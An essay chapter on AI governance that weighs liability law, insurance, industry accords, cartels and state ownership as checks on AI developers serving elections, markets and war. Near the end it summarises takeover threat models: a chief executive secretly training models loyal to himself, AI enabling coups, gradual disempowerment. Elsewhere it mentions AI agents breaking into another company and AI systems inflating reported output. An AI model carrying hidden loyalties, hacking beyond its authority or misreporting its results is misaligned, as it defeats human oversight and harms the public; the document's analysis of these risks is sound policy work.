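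The trust is supposed to be independent, and its trustees, who include former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial interest in the company. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, but for one of them a board committee can reject its choice and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The trust is therefore sure of only three seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

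Under this arrangement, an activist fund that wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military work could not vote out the directors who defended them. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so they may care less than most owners about maximizing profit. But each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, and would still have over $4 billion after giving away 80%.

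The counterargument is that this structure also stops shareholders from restraining the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the structure could protect research from demands for quick returns, but leaves decisions about acceptable uses to a small group. By the reasoning of Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, this is a serious loss, because investors who can't influence the company by voting can only sell their shares, which is usually less effective. If the founders decided in five years to build the weapons they now refuse to supply, a responsible majority of outside shareholders could not outvote them.

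How much is lost without a check from shareholders depends on how they would have voted. The vote results at Amazon and Microsoft suggest that they would seldom have restrained the company, so for now the protection from pressure probably matters more than the lost check. That could change if harmful contracts became large enough to tempt the founders, or if savers began telling their funds how to vote.

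Investors don't seem to mind giving up their votes. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Founders also control a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, and neither company has a trust that chooses directors. At Alphabet, a proposal to restrict military AI could win 60% of the votes the founders don't control and still get less than 30% of the total.

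OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint or remove every director, and that its safety committee can halt the release of a model. But many of the same people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told him that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

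Neither company has publicly shown that its overseers would stop a lucrative product. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. Anthropic will probably find that test harder to pass as a public company, because shareholders who can't win a vote can still sell, and employees will see the price of their own shares fall if they do.

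## Can liability, insurance or agreements between firms correct the incentive?

Even shareholders who don't care about the victims might give up a harmful contract if a court would make their company pay for the damage. In the hypothetical election contract, which cost the public $40 million, a 17.5% chance of having to pay that amount would have made the expected damages equal to the combined gain of the developer and the consultancy. An insurer could charge a yearly premium for that risk. Rival developers could also agree to refuse such work, so that the consultancy could not find a replacement.

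### Finding someone who can sue

Courts mostly apply one of two rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would remove a 5% chance of a $40 million loss, saving $2 million on average. A developer that skipped it would be negligent. If the safeguard cost $5 million, skipping it would be reasonable, and the developer would owe nothing if the loss occurred. Under strict liability, it would owe the full $40 million.

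Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for general AI models, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits that risky work brings to outsiders. A developer that had to pay for every harm but couldn't charge for those benefits might hold back useful models. The choice of rule hardly matters for a developer that knowingly sells a system for deceiving voters, since no court would call that reasonable care, but under either rule someone has to be able to sue.

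American federal courts generally hear claims only from people with a concrete injury of their own, and when lies change the result of an election, each voter shares the injury with millions of others. A losing candidate has a more personal loss but would have to prove that the lies changed the result and put a monetary value on the lost office. American law also protects much political lying as free speech.

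One of the largest payouts over election lies went to a company that makes voting machines. In 2023 Fox News paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle a defamation claim over false stories that its machines had rigged the 2020 election. The settlement compensated Dominion, which had customers and could estimate the business it stood to lose, but not the viewers who believed the stories.

Legislators can make such cases easier by fixing the damages in advance. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the League of Women Voters sued Steve Kramer and the telephone companies involved, but not the company whose software cloned the voice. It sued partly under a law that allows $500 for each illegal automated call, or up to three times as much if the violation was deliberate. Plaintiffs using that law don't have to show that a call changed a vote. The recording reportedly cost a dollar, but the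 damages for ten thousand calls would be at least $5 million.

Fixed damages have already cost an AI developer a large sum. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, the largest copyright settlement in history according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully copied, and the case involved nearly half a million books.

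Victims of market subversion are better placed to sue than voters, because they can show that they lost money. American competition law lets them claim three times their losses. If sellers overcharge customers by $10 million and have a one-in-three chance of losing in court, they will pay an average of $10 million in damages and gain nothing by colluding. If the chance is one in ten, they keep an average of $7 million. Firms whose pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement mostly escape these claims, and so does the developer of the underlying model, which sold a general tool and never set a price.

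### What protects military suppliers

In 1988 the Supreme Court created a special defence for companies that supply the American military. The case concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards and would not move against the water. A supplier is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

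A targeting system built to order for the Pentagon could meet these conditions. A general chatbot fits them less well, because its developer trained it before the Pentagon asked for anything. The duty to warn helps in either case, since a developer that hides its model's error rate risks losing the defence.

Foreign victims face more obstacles. Some American courts have dismissed claims against contractors who worked alongside troops in combat, and much of the evidence may be secret. In November 2024 a jury ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison, to pay $42 million to three Iraqis who were abused there. The case had begun 16 years earlier, and CACI appealed. Such a slow case would do little to deter a developer that discounts future costs or expects to be sold before the case ends.

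Product liability also assumes that something went wrong with the product. If an army deliberately fires an accurate missile at civilians, the missile has worked as designed.

### A harm larger than the company

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't fully deter it. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the problem in a passage that Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, reproduces. Ball imagined an attacker using one of Anthropic's models for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion, so the victims could take the whole company and still be owed $4.2 trillion. Ball concluded that firms have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if doing so costs them money now. (He has since acquired an interest in the subject. In *That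 Untravell'd World* (2026) he announced that he was joining OpenAI in July to run a policy team.)

Baker thinks "little incentive" is too vague and calculates its size. He assumes that half of the company's value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis, leaving at most $400 billion for claimants. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, society's expected loss is $500 million, but the company's is only $40 million. In a version where each extra dollar of safety spending achieves less than the one before, the company would choose to spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. At the company's level of spending, the public would still face an expected loss of more than $100 million.

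Anthropic's value has risen since Ball wrote. It was valued at $965 billion in late May (Fortune, *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation*, 2026). Before its shares began trading in November, investors expected it to be worth about $1.5 trillion. Even at that value, $3.5 trillion of the damage would go unpaid.

The $5 trillion figure is also extreme. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack causing $100 billion of damage, a fiftieth as much. It estimates that damage on this scale would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, some 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. A company worth $1.5 trillion might survive a $100 billion bill.

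Such a company could pay for the damage in the election contract, but its customer is more likely to be judgment-proof. If the consultancy has only $1 million in the bank, even a certain $40 million judgment would cost it only $1 million, and the two firms would still gain $6 million between them. Holding the developer liable as well would stop the deal, because the developer has the money to pay. So for elections and markets, whether the law lets victims recover damages from developers matters more than how rich the developers are. A war started by an AI system's error is closer to Ball's example, since no company could pay for the damage.

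### What Europe's new rules leave out

From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. Manufacturers, including AI developers, must pay for harm caused by defects even if they were not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

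The rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Each country must also write them into its own law. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or medically recognised psychological damage | Yes |
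| Damage to a person's property | Yes, unless they use it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless they use it for work |
| Lost money, with no injury or damage | No |
| Loss of privacy, or discrimination | No |
| Losses suffered by a company | No |

The directive helps claimants with proof, which could matter a great deal to those who can't see inside a model. A court can order a developer to hand over relevant evidence, and it will presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The directive suits cases with an identifiable victim. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes one such case, an American lawsuit that OpenAI faced in June 2026 over a teenager's fatal overdose.

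These liability rules do very little about election manipulation, market subversion or war. A voter who believed a lie has suffered none of the listed kinds of injury or damage, and the rules don't cover a driver who overpaid for petrol, because the loss is purely financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that a company selling an AI agent that spends its users' money is liable under its own brand if the agent injures somebody, but not if it wastes a user's savings. The rules might cover a faulty drone that injured someone in Europe, but most victims of military AI will be elsewhere.

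The directive also exempts free, open-source software that people supply outside any business. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the people who wrote it are not. This is fair to volunteers, but it leaves nobody to sue if a propaganda network runs a free model itself.

The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault, which can cover more kinds of loss. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, also argued for new rules in an interview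 with Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

Much of the recent interest in liability comes from AI agents hacking other companies. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman suggested a liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators of both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. That wording might be broad enough to cover deceptive campaign tools, but voters, unlike hacked companies, don't have lawyers or measurable losses.

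### What an insurer charges for

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of owing $100 million. An insurer has to charge at least $2 million a year to cover that. If the insurer can see that better monitoring would halve the risk, it can offer to cut the premium by $1 million, and the developer will then pay up to $1 million a year for monitoring. The insurer can also refuse cover to a developer that won't allow an inspection.

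Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else will pay. LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts this danger but argues that insurers often still reduce harm when their customers had too little reason to take care before they were insured. For example, fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, so owners left to themselves will spend too little on it. AI developers also have too little reason to take care.

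But an insurer prices what its customer might owe, which can be far less than the harm. If no voter can sue over the $40 million of damage in the election contract, the insurer charges nothing for it. Liability policies also usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a developer that knowingly sold the system couldn't buy cover for it. Insurers commonly exclude war as well. In 2023 Lloyd's of London made its insurers exclude the worst state-backed cyberattacks, after other insurers had spent years disputing the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion claim for damage from a Russian cyberattack.

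Insurers also need data to set premiums. If five developers each buy cover for 20 years, the insurer has 100 developer-years of claims history. On average, a 1% annual risk would produce one loss in that time and a 2% risk would produce two, so the insurer could hardly tell from the record whether to charge twice as much. The models would also have changed completely over those 20 years.

A bigger obstacle is that AI losses can happen all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing that amount. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and seldom much more. If all 10,000 use the same model and share the same hidden flaw, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then $10 billion in a single year. The average annual payout is the same, but a $10 billion year could bankrupt the insurer.

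Insurers have both sold cover for AI and tried to avoid it. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up AIUC began offering insurance for AI agents together with a safety standard and audits. AIUC earns money if businesses trust its certificate, so its own account of how much it reduces risk is weak evidence until there are insurance claims to check it against.

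Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to exclude them. Insurers may find the risk impossible to price, but they also gain by removing AI from ordinary policies and selling that cover separately.

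The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover through the broker Aon, though one source put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle its copyright case. Ball's $5 trillion is far more than insurers could cover. They paid about $137 billion worldwide for natural catastrophes in 2024, according to the reinsurer Swiss Re.

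### The election accord of 2024

Developers can also make promises to one another. At a security conference in Munich in February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. Seven more signed later. The signatories promised to work on ways of labelling and tracing AI-generated media, assess the risks of their models, look for deceptive material on their platforms and tell the public what they were doing.

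The accord covered only audio, images and video that faked candidates or officials or gave false information about how to vote. It did not cover text, such as the comments that STOIC produced with ChatGPT. Companies promised to respond "appropriately" to fakes but did not promise to remove them, and the accord had no penalties or independent inspector.

Signatories did some of what they had promised. Several adopted a common standard for labelling the origin of images. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American presidential candidates and their running mates in the month before the vote. That figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how many requests got through. In July 2024, five months after X signed, its owner Elon Musk used the platform to share a video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, without labelling it. X faced no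 consequences under the accord.

The 2024 elections did not bring the flood of deepfakes that many people had predicted, but the accord can't explain much of that, because propagandists could easily have used tools from companies that never signed. By 2026 the Brennan Center's researchers were again getting convincing fake evidence of fraud from the signatories' products. The accord seems to have led companies to adopt inexpensive measures, such as a shared labelling standard, but few that would have lost them customers.

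### Should rivals be allowed to collude?

The economist James Miller suggests letting AI firms collude to slow the race to superintelligence. Adam Smith complained that when people in the same trade meet, "the conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public". Governments normally forbid cartels because they raise firms' profits and reduce innovation, but Miller wants AI firms to innovate more slowly.

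Miller admits that the firms might become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world. A more ordinary danger is that executives who may lawfully discuss when to release a model can easily go on to discuss what to charge for it. Outsiders would also struggle to tell a pause for safety from one that saved the firms the expense of competing. His proposal deals with superintelligence, so a cartel would still profit from selling deceptive campaign tools.

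Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, also see some good in market power, but because it can speed up progress rather than encourage restraint. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to push them to innovate but not so much that they can't profit from an invention. An industry with about four leading developers may be close to that point, so Goldstein and Salib would leave its structure alone for now. They sympathise with worries about extinction but treat them as a separate question, and they would rely on regulation to deal with the harms AI does to outsiders.

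Goldstein and Salib argue that about six months after the best model appears, rivals can cheaply train one as good, and often give it away. That would make Miller's cartel hard to sustain. If the leaders agreed to pause, they would have to bring in those followers, including the Chinese ones, or lose their lead within months. Goldstein and Salib also sketch a future in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue and a profit margin of only 1%. A company that then spent another 1% of revenue on checking its customers would make no profit. By Shleifer's reasoning about competition and ethics, we should expect it to check very little.

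American law makes no general exception for cartels with good intentions. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Courts might reject the same defense from AI developers that agreed to delay better models.

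In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Executives can lawfully say publicly that slowing down would be good, so the subscribers will need to show that the companies agreed to slow down. But even a weak case can make lawyers nervous about future meetings on safety.

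Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods or warnings about dangerous users. An agreement to hold back products would need stronger legal protection, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what regulators advise.

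### Limits on capability, and limits on use

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model's next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

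Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it as the measure would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A developer could then make its model far more capable while its perplexity hardly changed.

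Even if capability could be measured perfectly, limiting it would do little about manipulated elections or markets, because those uses don't require the most capable models. El and Zou's models, which learned to write more disinformation, were small enough for anyone to run. The pricing programs that learned to punish price cuts were little more than tables of numbers. Limits on capability could do more about war, because armies may want the strongest model available for planning or hacking, but the limits would not stop an army from putting a permitted model in an autonomous weapon.

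About 1,337 people from the main Western AI companies have also asked the United States to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their statement too concerns general capability, as does most of the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes this bipartisan bill, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports aimed at catastrophic risks.

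An agreement about uses would be more directly relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If all the companies on the Pentagon's classified networks had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon could not have found a replacement within hours. But competitors who jointly refuse to sell except on agreed terms risk breaking antitrust law on group boycotts. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would avoid that problem.

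### Where the law has to come first

Developers can already take some private measures with little help from the law, such as labelling images, warning one another about an influence operation and forbidding particular uses in their contracts. These measures are cheap and earn companies some goodwill, but a firm can drop any measure that becomes expensive.

Liability for election manipulation requires a legislature to specify who may sue and set damages for each violation, as the law on automated calls does. For market subversion, the right to triple damages already deters agreements between sellers, but not collusion without an agreement. Insurers can then put a price on these legal risks, but a developer that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Governments deal with the same problem among drivers by making insurance compulsory.

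Auditors depend on the state too. Under one popular proposal, private organisations would certify AI systems against safety goals set by the government, and developers would get some protection from lawsuits in return. Stout (2026) objects in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that these organisations would need licences, access to company secrets and the power to withdraw a certificate, so the scheme would rearrange government oversight rather than replace it. Developers would also be paying their own auditors, as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before 2008. Stout prefers clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and closer checks on who gets access to the riskiest abilities. That would suit deceptive campaign tools better than certifying a whole model, since the same model can write both honest and deceptive campaign material.

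Military AI is the hardest case for all these tools, because the government that would have to write the law is also the customer. It can require suppliers to carry insurance or let foreign victims sue them, but it would pay for both through higher prices.

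## Would states without capitalist firms behave better?

Most military AI comes from companies that profit from selling it, so one possible remedy is to remove the profit. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Lovely (2024) argues that capitalism makes AI more dangerous because companies seeking profit keep "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". He is mainly worried about human extinction, but the argument also applies to elections, markets and wars.

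His best example is Google's response to the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022. Google declared a "code red" and in early 2023 rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although employees had called it "a pathological liar". Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, gained nearly $1 trillion in market value in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

Lovely also describes how money changed AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all started as independent organisations with a mission, then came to depend on much larger technology companies. An employee of a leading developer told him that its leaders wanted profit mainly as a way to raise funds, but that investors then pressed for more of it.

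His later book, *Obsolete*, treats the replacement of human workers as a problem of political economy, according to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick makes a similar argument about democracy. He thinks AI could erode it just by concentrating capital further, even if the technology works as intended and nobody means any harm.

The Bard episode is good evidence that competition can lead companies to overrule staff who want more caution. It is weaker evidence against capitalism, because America has no leading state-owned developer to compare with Google. Critics of Lovely's argument therefore usually point to a country that abolished private industry.

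### Weapons without shareholders

The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without a profit motive, and it handled them badly. In 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours while anthrax drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet count as 96 cases and 66 deaths, though witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat.

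The Soviet Union wasn't just keeping up with a capitalist rival. President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. Four years later the Sverdlovsk plant was preparing anthrax for missiles, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*. (Some Soviet officials believed the Americans were secretly cheating too.)

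The two countries' records on plutonium look much more alike. Private contractors ran the Hanford plant in Washington State for the American government, while the Soviet state ran the Mayak plant in the Urals. Carnegie Council (2017), introducing an interview with the historian Kate Brown, says that each plant released almost four times as much radiation as the Chernobyl disaster. Physics World's *Plutonium's toxic legacy* gives a figure of two Chernobyls, so these estimates are rough. In *Plutonium Towns in the Cold War*, a review of Brown's book, Hamblin (2014) describes contamination, secrecy and cover-ups at both plants.

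Remapping Debate (2014) attributes Hanford's releases to a military and corporate habit of putting production before safety. Profit can't explain the releases in the plant's first years, because DuPont built and ran it then for a fee of one dollar. People living near Hanford and Mayak also did little to restrain the plants. Most were content to trade their rights for material security, according to the Wilson Center, and residents of Ozersk, the closed city beside Mayak, voted to keep their fences even after the Soviet Union collapsed.

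The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other and took similar risks under different kinds of ownership, so fear probably mattered more than who owned the factories. But the Soviet Union lacked a free press and independent courts as well as private firms, so we can't infer from its record how a democracy with a publicly owned AI industry would behave. Even a free press was slow to expose the radioactive releases at Hanford, most of which the US government kept secret until 1986.

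### Votes and prices without profit

Ownership matters more for elections. Soviet ballots usually listed one approved candidate, so nobody needed to hire a consultancy to deceive voters. The Soviet government still deceived people abroad. In 1983 the KGB planted a story in a pro-Soviet Indian newspaper claiming that American scientists had created AIDS, and Soviet outlets later spread it worldwide. Abolishing private firms would put companies like STOIC out of business and end the AI industry's spending on candidates, but governments could still run their own influence operations.

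The absence of capitalist firms matters most for markets, because a country without private sellers or shares has no cartels and no share prices to manipulate. A state that owns every petrol station can simply set a high price. But people can still cheat whoever sets their targets. In Uzbekistan in the 1970s and early 1980s, officials reported huge quantities of cotton that nobody had grown, and the Soviet state paid for it. An AI system rewarded for reported output could learn to inflate the reports, much as El and Zou's models learned to embellish what they wrote for customers and voters.

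### China's mixture

China combines private firms, state direction and military demand. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world, so both clearly have commercial motives. But Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and has put vast resources into research, partly for military purposes. He sees a parallel in the close ties between American technology companies and their government. He also cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that inventing a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička adds that rulers who want a technology may hire others to invent it.

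In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state's Academy of Sciences, had used AI to run influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company denied building a network of fake accounts. If the documents are accurate, GoLaxy was making money by meeting a political demand that would have existed without the firm or its profit.

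A government may also have reasons for caution that a company lacks. It has to worry about unrest, so it might delay a product that would put millions of people out of work. China requires developers to assess many public chatbots for security risks. But the same rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so they protect the ruling party from criticism as well as the public from harm.

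Private ownership gives Chinese firms little protection if they oppose the state. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from going public in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. American developers can at least challenge their government in court, as Anthropic did, and sometimes win.

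### Soldiers who refuse

Rulers want obedient forces and favourable votes no matter who owns the AI developers. They have always needed other people to provide both, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev wanted elite KGB troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops' commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. If a plotter needs ten commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, all ten will obey only about 11% of the time. If machines that always obey replace seven of them, the chance rises to 51%, and if machines replace all ten, the plotter no longer needs any commander's consent.

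The researchers, who work at a non-profit research group, describe three ways AI could make a coup easier:

- A president could openly demand that military AI put his orders first, citing his position as commander-in-chief.
- A developer's chief executive could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, then have that model build the same loyalty into its successors, including ones the army buys.
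- A few officials or executives could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack an army's machines.

A coup doesn't require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened. Both democracies and autocracies face this danger.

The argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published it, including robots that can replace soldiers. AI has improved greatly since then, but no army can yet do without people. Armies also have good reason to reject weapons that obey one person. Davidson and his colleagues accept that armies will be careful, but think a war, or the fear of losing one, could rush them. They also point out that it is hard to specify what a machine should do if a president and a court disagree about which orders are legal.

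AI systems could also make coups harder. A soldier may obey an illegal order because he is frightened or wants a promotion, while a well-designed system would refuse it every time. Forethought wants developers to build such systems. Governments may not want to buy them, though, since one of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic was that its model might refuse orders during an operation. And a leader who fears that rivals will use AI to seize power may put his own allies in charge of it first.

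### When a government needs fewer people

Institutions could stop serving people without anyone plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight and run the administration. Even dictators need the police to cooperate. If AI did these jobs, citizens might keep the vote but lose much of the bargaining power behind it.

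Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year on schools, and that schooling later brings in $15 billion in extra tax. A ruler interested only in revenue keeps the schools open. If AI does most of the work and the extra tax falls to $2 billion, the same ruler closes them. Voters could object, but an automated police force might make protests easier to predict and stop.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Norway has remained democratic despite its great oil wealth, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Its example is therefore mainly a reason to strengthen institutions before governments can do without their citizens' work.

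According to the paper, competition is likely to push states towards automation, because a country that insists on human officers and officials could fall behind one that doesn't. Companies face the same pressure. Each step may look sensible and even improve public services, and the paper concedes that citizens could be safer and richer for a while.

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI earned. Presidents and chief executives would also have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and could ask AI systems for warnings if those systems were honest. The post therefore expects power to pass to a small elite rather than away from humanity as a whole. I find the prediction about the elite persuasive, but a small, unaccountable elite could still rig elections or turn an army on its own citizens.

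Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing will strike, protest and vote for parties that promise to stop it. Historical precedent supports him, but strikes work because employers need the strikers. So resistance is most likely to succeed early, while governments and firms still depend on human labour.

Another objection is that losing power may not be so bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett points out that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. But most aristocrats who lost influence peacefully kept their property and legal protection. Citizens whom a government no longer needs would have to hope that it continued to protect them.

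### What independent firms can do

Capitalism restrains governments to some extent. An independent firm can refuse a contract, as Anthropic did. It can compete for customers who don't trust a rival, and some users switched to Claude during that dispute. Its owners can also pay for political opposition, though AI companies and their executives have also donated to the president's supporters. If the state ran the only developer, citizens would lose all these checks, and officials who objected to a project could not take their skills to a competitor.

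Having several suppliers also protects an army against a disloyal one. If five firms each supplied a fifth of its autonomous weapons, a chief executive who had secretly made his company's machines loyal to himself would control only a fifth of them. That might still be enough for a coup, since some coups have needed few troops. Having several suppliers does less to restrain a president, who could buy all the weapons from whichever firm agreed to build machines that obey him.

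The number of independent firms may also shrink. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only three companies had ever led the rankings on one difficult science test, and expected rising costs to leave fewer developers at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic because they think rivals can catch up within about six months. But even several rich firms may not be very independent if they all need the government's permission to build power lines and its goodwill to avoid being labelled a supply-chain risk.

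Forethought's researchers are unsure whether private competition is safer than a public project. Their paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging the West's efforts would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. Their paper *AGI and World Government* favors having a temporary coalition of democracies lead the first AGI project, rather than a private company or a single state, if that project might become a world government.

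A state can also own an organisation without letting whoever is in office control it. Britain's government can't tell the BBC what to broadcast on the news, and many countries have state-owned central banks that set interest rates independently of politicians. A public AI developer could have similar protection, but governments would be more tempted to interfere with one that also supplied the army.

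### Changing the owner and keeping the rival

Changing who owns organisations removes some motives to behave badly, but others remain as long as the organisations are rivals. Suppose the employees of two AI developers bought out all the investors and shared the profits equally. The firms would no longer face pressure from shareholders, but each would still lose customers if the other launched first. In the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to test a product, both would still launch immediately. Two worker-owned petrol stations would also still earn more if their pricing software kept prices high.

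| | Depends on private ownership | Remains between rivals of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Influence for hire, and company money for candidates | Parties' and states' wish to win or to weaken an opponent |
| Markets | Manipulation of share prices | High prices between separate sellers, and false reports to meet targets |
| War | Suppliers' lobbying for orders | Arms races, and secrecy about accidents |

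Merging rivals into one organisation can end the race only among those rivals. If the United States and China each nationalised their AI developers, companies within each country would stop racing one another, but the two armies would have as much reason to race as before. Each government would also control its only supplier, and engineers who dissented would have no competitor to join.
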